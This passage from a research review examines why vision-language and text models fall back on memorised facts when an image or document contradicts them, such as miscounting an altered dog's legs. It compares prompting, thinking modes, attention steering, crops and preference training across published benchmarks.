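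For pictures, Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were digitally altered and added the instruction "Count only what you actually see." Models' average accuracy on CounterCount's altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, and the share of answers giving the remembered count fell by 4.8 points. The warning had little effect on normal pictures, so it did not make models reject ordinary counts. People scored 97.5% without the warning and 97.8% with it.

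Even with the warning, models were wrong almost half the time, whereas the text models in the Three Regimes tests always followed the document when told to use nothing else.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on in four models, the smallest and largest they tested from each of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points on sentence completion. The share of answers giving the remembered count fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points, respectively.

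These gains come from a single run. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the thinking runs used random sampling while the ordinary runs always took the most likely word. Still, the gains should have been much larger if the models could count the extra parts reliably when given more time.

Paraselli and colleagues tested written reasoning on conflicts between a false statement and the model's memory. They prompted the model to identify the person, building or artwork, consider both the statement and its own knowledge, and then answer. The model had to write the name and three or four sentences of reasoning. To avoid favouring either source, they used two worked examples about companies, one answered from memory and one from the statement. The table gives the share of answers from memory without and with reasoning.

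| Model | Name, without | Name, with | Photograph, without | Photograph, with | Gap, without | Gap, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4% | 15.3% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.2% | 31.7% | 31.1% | 27.2 | 15.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.1% | 2.5% | 62.0% | 33.1% | 30.0 | 30.6 |

Reasoning made Ministral follow the statement much more often, but the increase was about the same for names and photographs, so the gap between them remained. Gemma's gap narrowed only because it answered from memory more often when the question used a name.

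Paraselli and colleagues see this as further support for their explanation that a false statement fails to suppress recall from a photograph because recognition comes too late. But under that explanation, the gap should shrink once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", because it then has a name to match to the statement. Perhaps the photograph's tokens already contain "Paris" and the model can still draw on them when it answers. Removing the photograph after the model has written the name would test this.

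Reasoning doesn't resolve the conflict in text models either. Sun and colleagues made their models write an explanation before choosing an answer, yet plausible contradictions still sharply lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for memory. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined what such reasoning contains, using 200 PopQA questions and eight models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice because each was tested with thinking on and off.

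In 71 cases about obscure subjects, a model accepted a false document under one prompt and rejected it under another, but its reasoning barely changed. The two explanations had an average similarity of 0.784, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

In one case, two responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 both said that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, but only one rejected the document's claim that he was a politician. The other accepted it. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer, based on 12 cases.

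The written reasoning is therefore a better guide to which facts a model has recalled than to why it chose a source. Models still followed clear instructions while reasoning step by step. When told to answer only from the document, all eight did so in 95% to 99% of cases.

The mix of familiar and unfamiliar content also affects how well models reason about a document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced varying shares of the people, places and other entities in documents with invented ones, then tested how well models reasoned about the altered text. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half, but partly recovered when every entity was invented. This pattern held for all the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B.

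A half-invented document is much like the picture of the five-legged dog, because its familiar names prompt a model to recall facts that its claims contradict. If the comparison holds, models should count an invented creature's legs more accurately than the dog's, unless their main difficulty is counting itself.

### Directing attention to the counted parts

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested whether models fail to use evidence they have already taken in. They marked the altered parts by hand and measured the attention from the final position to those parts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these parts received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. This correlation does not show that more attention caused the correct answers, because a part that is easy to see could both attract attention and be easy to count.

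They therefore increased the attention directly. The method adds log α to a head's attention scores for the marked tokens before the scores become shares that add up to one, which multiplies these tokens' weight by α. If the tokens receive 2% of a head's attention, setting α = 3 raises their share to 0.06 / (0.98 + 0.06), or about 5.8%. The researchers changed only the 5% to 10% of heads that already attended most to the marked parts. In some versions, they also hid the rest of the picture from those heads.

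All 14 open models improved, by between 0.9 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 5.8 points (Qwen3-VL-8B). The next table shows the average change on altered pictures, in percentage points, for this method and the study's other remedies.

| Remedy | Models | Correct answers | Remembered counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about altered pictures | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Blurring all but the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
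| Thinking mode | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Accuracy on altered pictures is 42 points lower than on normal ones, so each remedy closes about a tenth of the gap at most. The attention figure is also an upper limit, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported whichever scored best on the same pictures.

They conclude that models have some of the evidence they need but underuse it, since the method only changes the weight of tokens already in the model. That is reasonable, but marking the right region also gives the model new information about where to look, which a user could supply only after finding the altered part.

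The small gain also limits how much a lack of attention to the image can explain. It is consistent with the possibility, raised by the redrawn pictures in *Seeing or Knowing?*, that the model's vectors still encode the legs but the model can't turn that information into a number. If so, extra attention to the image wouldn't fix the problem.

### Crops and close-ups

Some systems let a model crop or enlarge part of a picture before it answers. *Seeing What Is Actually There* tested whether this helps when a picture contradicts an expectation. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, covers missing parts, counts, fashion logos, the features of common objects, and brain scans. For the scans, the researchers replaced the tumour region with the same region from a different type of scan, and the model had to detect the mismatch.

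The main prompts mentioned the usual expectation before asking the question, which made the test harder. The researchers prepared the crops and enlargements around the altered region in advance. In a separate test, they showed the altered picture next to the original. The table gives accuracy on the altered picture alone and the change in points with each aid. For each model, it shows whichever of the two views worked better on average.

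| Model | Altered picture alone | Crop or enlargement | Original alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | +4.5 | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | +11.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.6% | −1.4 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | −2.2 | +9.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.5% | +0.5 | +4.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | −5.7 | +4.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.7% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.5% | −0.7 | +11.4 |

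The views helped the two closed models, but five of the six open models did worse even with the better view. InternVL3.5-38B gave fewer remembered answers with a crop, but its unclear or irrelevant answers rose by 8.5 points. Accuracy fell, so measuring only the rate of remembered answers would have wrongly suggested an improvement.

Across all eight models, even the most useful view lowered counting accuracy by 3.1 points and slightly increased the share of remembered answers. This is surprising because removing the background had more than doubled accuracy on VLMBias. One possible reason is that a crop around a bird's wings still shows a bird, so it can trigger the same expectation.

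Showing the original picture alongside the altered one helped seven of the eight models, and counting was among the areas that improved. In VLMBias, by contrast, leading models rarely noticed an extra leg even when shown the normal animal alongside. The two tests used different pictures and questions, so a comparison may help only when the change is easy enough to see. In ordinary use, models rarely have an unaltered original to compare with.

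An autonomous system would also have to find the right region itself, which PriVE-Bench didn't test. In text, the nearest equivalent of cropping is quoting the sentence that answers the question. The models in Sun and colleagues' study did this about equally well with and without a conflict. But a quoted sentence usually states the answer, while a model given a close-up of five legs still has to count them.

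### Training towards the evidence or the facts

Training can change a model's behaviour without a special prompt. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Each prompt contains a passage that contradicts a known fact. The reasoning in the preferred answer is based on the passage, and in the rejected answer on the real facts.

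*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and learns from the rewards they receive. GPT-4o writes the training questions and passages from simple recorded facts. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require reasoning, some contain inconsistencies, and others are based on facts altered to contradict common sense. A model can't correctly answer questions about the altered facts from memory, so training on them discourages it from ignoring the passage.

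In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the opposite direction, to rely less on misleading images. They showed it 1,834 false passages from NQ-Swap as images and trained it to give the true answer. They added 786 examples in which a picture contradicted a written claim. A separate DPO run used the true answer as the preferred one and the false passage's answer as the rejected one.

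They tested these methods on ConflictQA, giving the model one false passage as text and another as an image. They also tried steering the model's internal vectors towards text, and prompting it to consider both sources. In the table, positive scores mean the model followed the image more often, negative scores mean it followed the text more often, and zero means it followed each equally often.

| Remedy and model | Image first, before | Image first, after | Text first, before | Text first, after |
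|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, GPT-5.4 | +1.80 | +71.26 | +63.37 | +80.49 |
| Prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.97 | −17.54 | +73.82 | +45.69 |
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.97 | −67.07 | +73.82 | +52.04 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.89 | −88.08 | +68.47 | +65.57 |
| Strongest steering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −38.64 | −86.96 | +77.77 | +60.00 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best and prompting isn't reliable. The prompt made GPT-5.4 far less balanced, but it brought Qwen closer to a balanced score of zero than fine-tuning did, whichever source came first. DPO and steering pushed Qwen towards the text in both orders, which reduced the imbalance in one order and worsened it in the other. Both passages in this test are false, so a balanced score doesn't mean better answers.

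Results with a single passage better show whether training helped the model use evidence well. Before fine-tuning, it followed 92.9% of false passages supplied as images and 80.4% of true ones that corrected its memory. Afterwards the figures were 83.3% and 83.9%. The trained model followed true and false passages at nearly the same rate, so it had lost a tendency to follow false ones more often but had not learned to tell the two apart, although Lee and colleagues present the result as selective use of evidence. The gain on true passages may also be due to chance, since the percentages would fit a test with as few as 56 questions, in which the gain would be two answers.

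The same results hint that training on one kind of conflict may carry over to another. All the false passages in the training data were images, but the published figures imply that the model also followed fewer false typed passages after training, about 83% compared with 88% before. This transfer is narrow, because an image of a passage contains the same words as the typed version. It doesn't show that training on false statements would help a model count a dog's legs.

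The WhatIfVis benchmark, which Li and colleagues built for *Seeing or Knowing?*, could be used for a stricter test. It pairs each altered picture with a sentence that makes the same claim. The pairs cover colour, count, size, weight, and place or time. Researchers could train a model only on the sentences and test it on the pictures, then do the reverse. If the two conflicts share a mechanism for choosing a source, training on either should improve both.

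### When the evidence is the wrong source

The two DPO experiments reward opposite answers when a passage is false. *Context-DPO* rewards the passage's answer, while Lee and colleagues reward the true one. The first approach suits tasks such as summarising a document, and the second suits tasks such as resisting misinformation, but a model trained for one would make mistakes in the other.

The same problem affects models that grade other models' answers. In one case from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommended treating a toothache at home with motor oil, and a model repeated this when asked whether home treatment was possible. The expected answer was "yes", but GPT-4o, the grader, marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. Making the grader rely more on the supplied material could fix such errors, but Sun and colleagues warn that it could also make the grader more vulnerable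 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read.

Models can also make the opposite error with pictures, following the image when a question is about things in general. Li and colleagues showed a model a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image and asked for the rind's usual colour. It answered "red". Increasing attention to the image would probably make this error more common. So would CounterCount's warning to count only what is visible, if the question were how many legs dogs normally have. CounterCount's questions are only about the pictures, so it can't measure this effect.

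Li and colleagues' fine-tuning avoids teaching the model a fixed preference for either the evidence or its memory. The same question and evidence appear in training with two instructions, one to use the evidence and one to ignore it, and each instruction has its own correct answer. A model that always followed the image, or always followed memory, would get half of these examples wrong. The training improved control over which source the model used, and this carried over to other domains, though control with images fell further behind control with text as models grew.

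This approach still needs someone to indicate the right source. The wording of a question about a picture usually does that, by referring to "this dog" or to dogs in general. A question about a retrieved document is often less clear. Someone who asks where a building is wants the true answer, but the question doesn't show whether the document or the model's memory is right.
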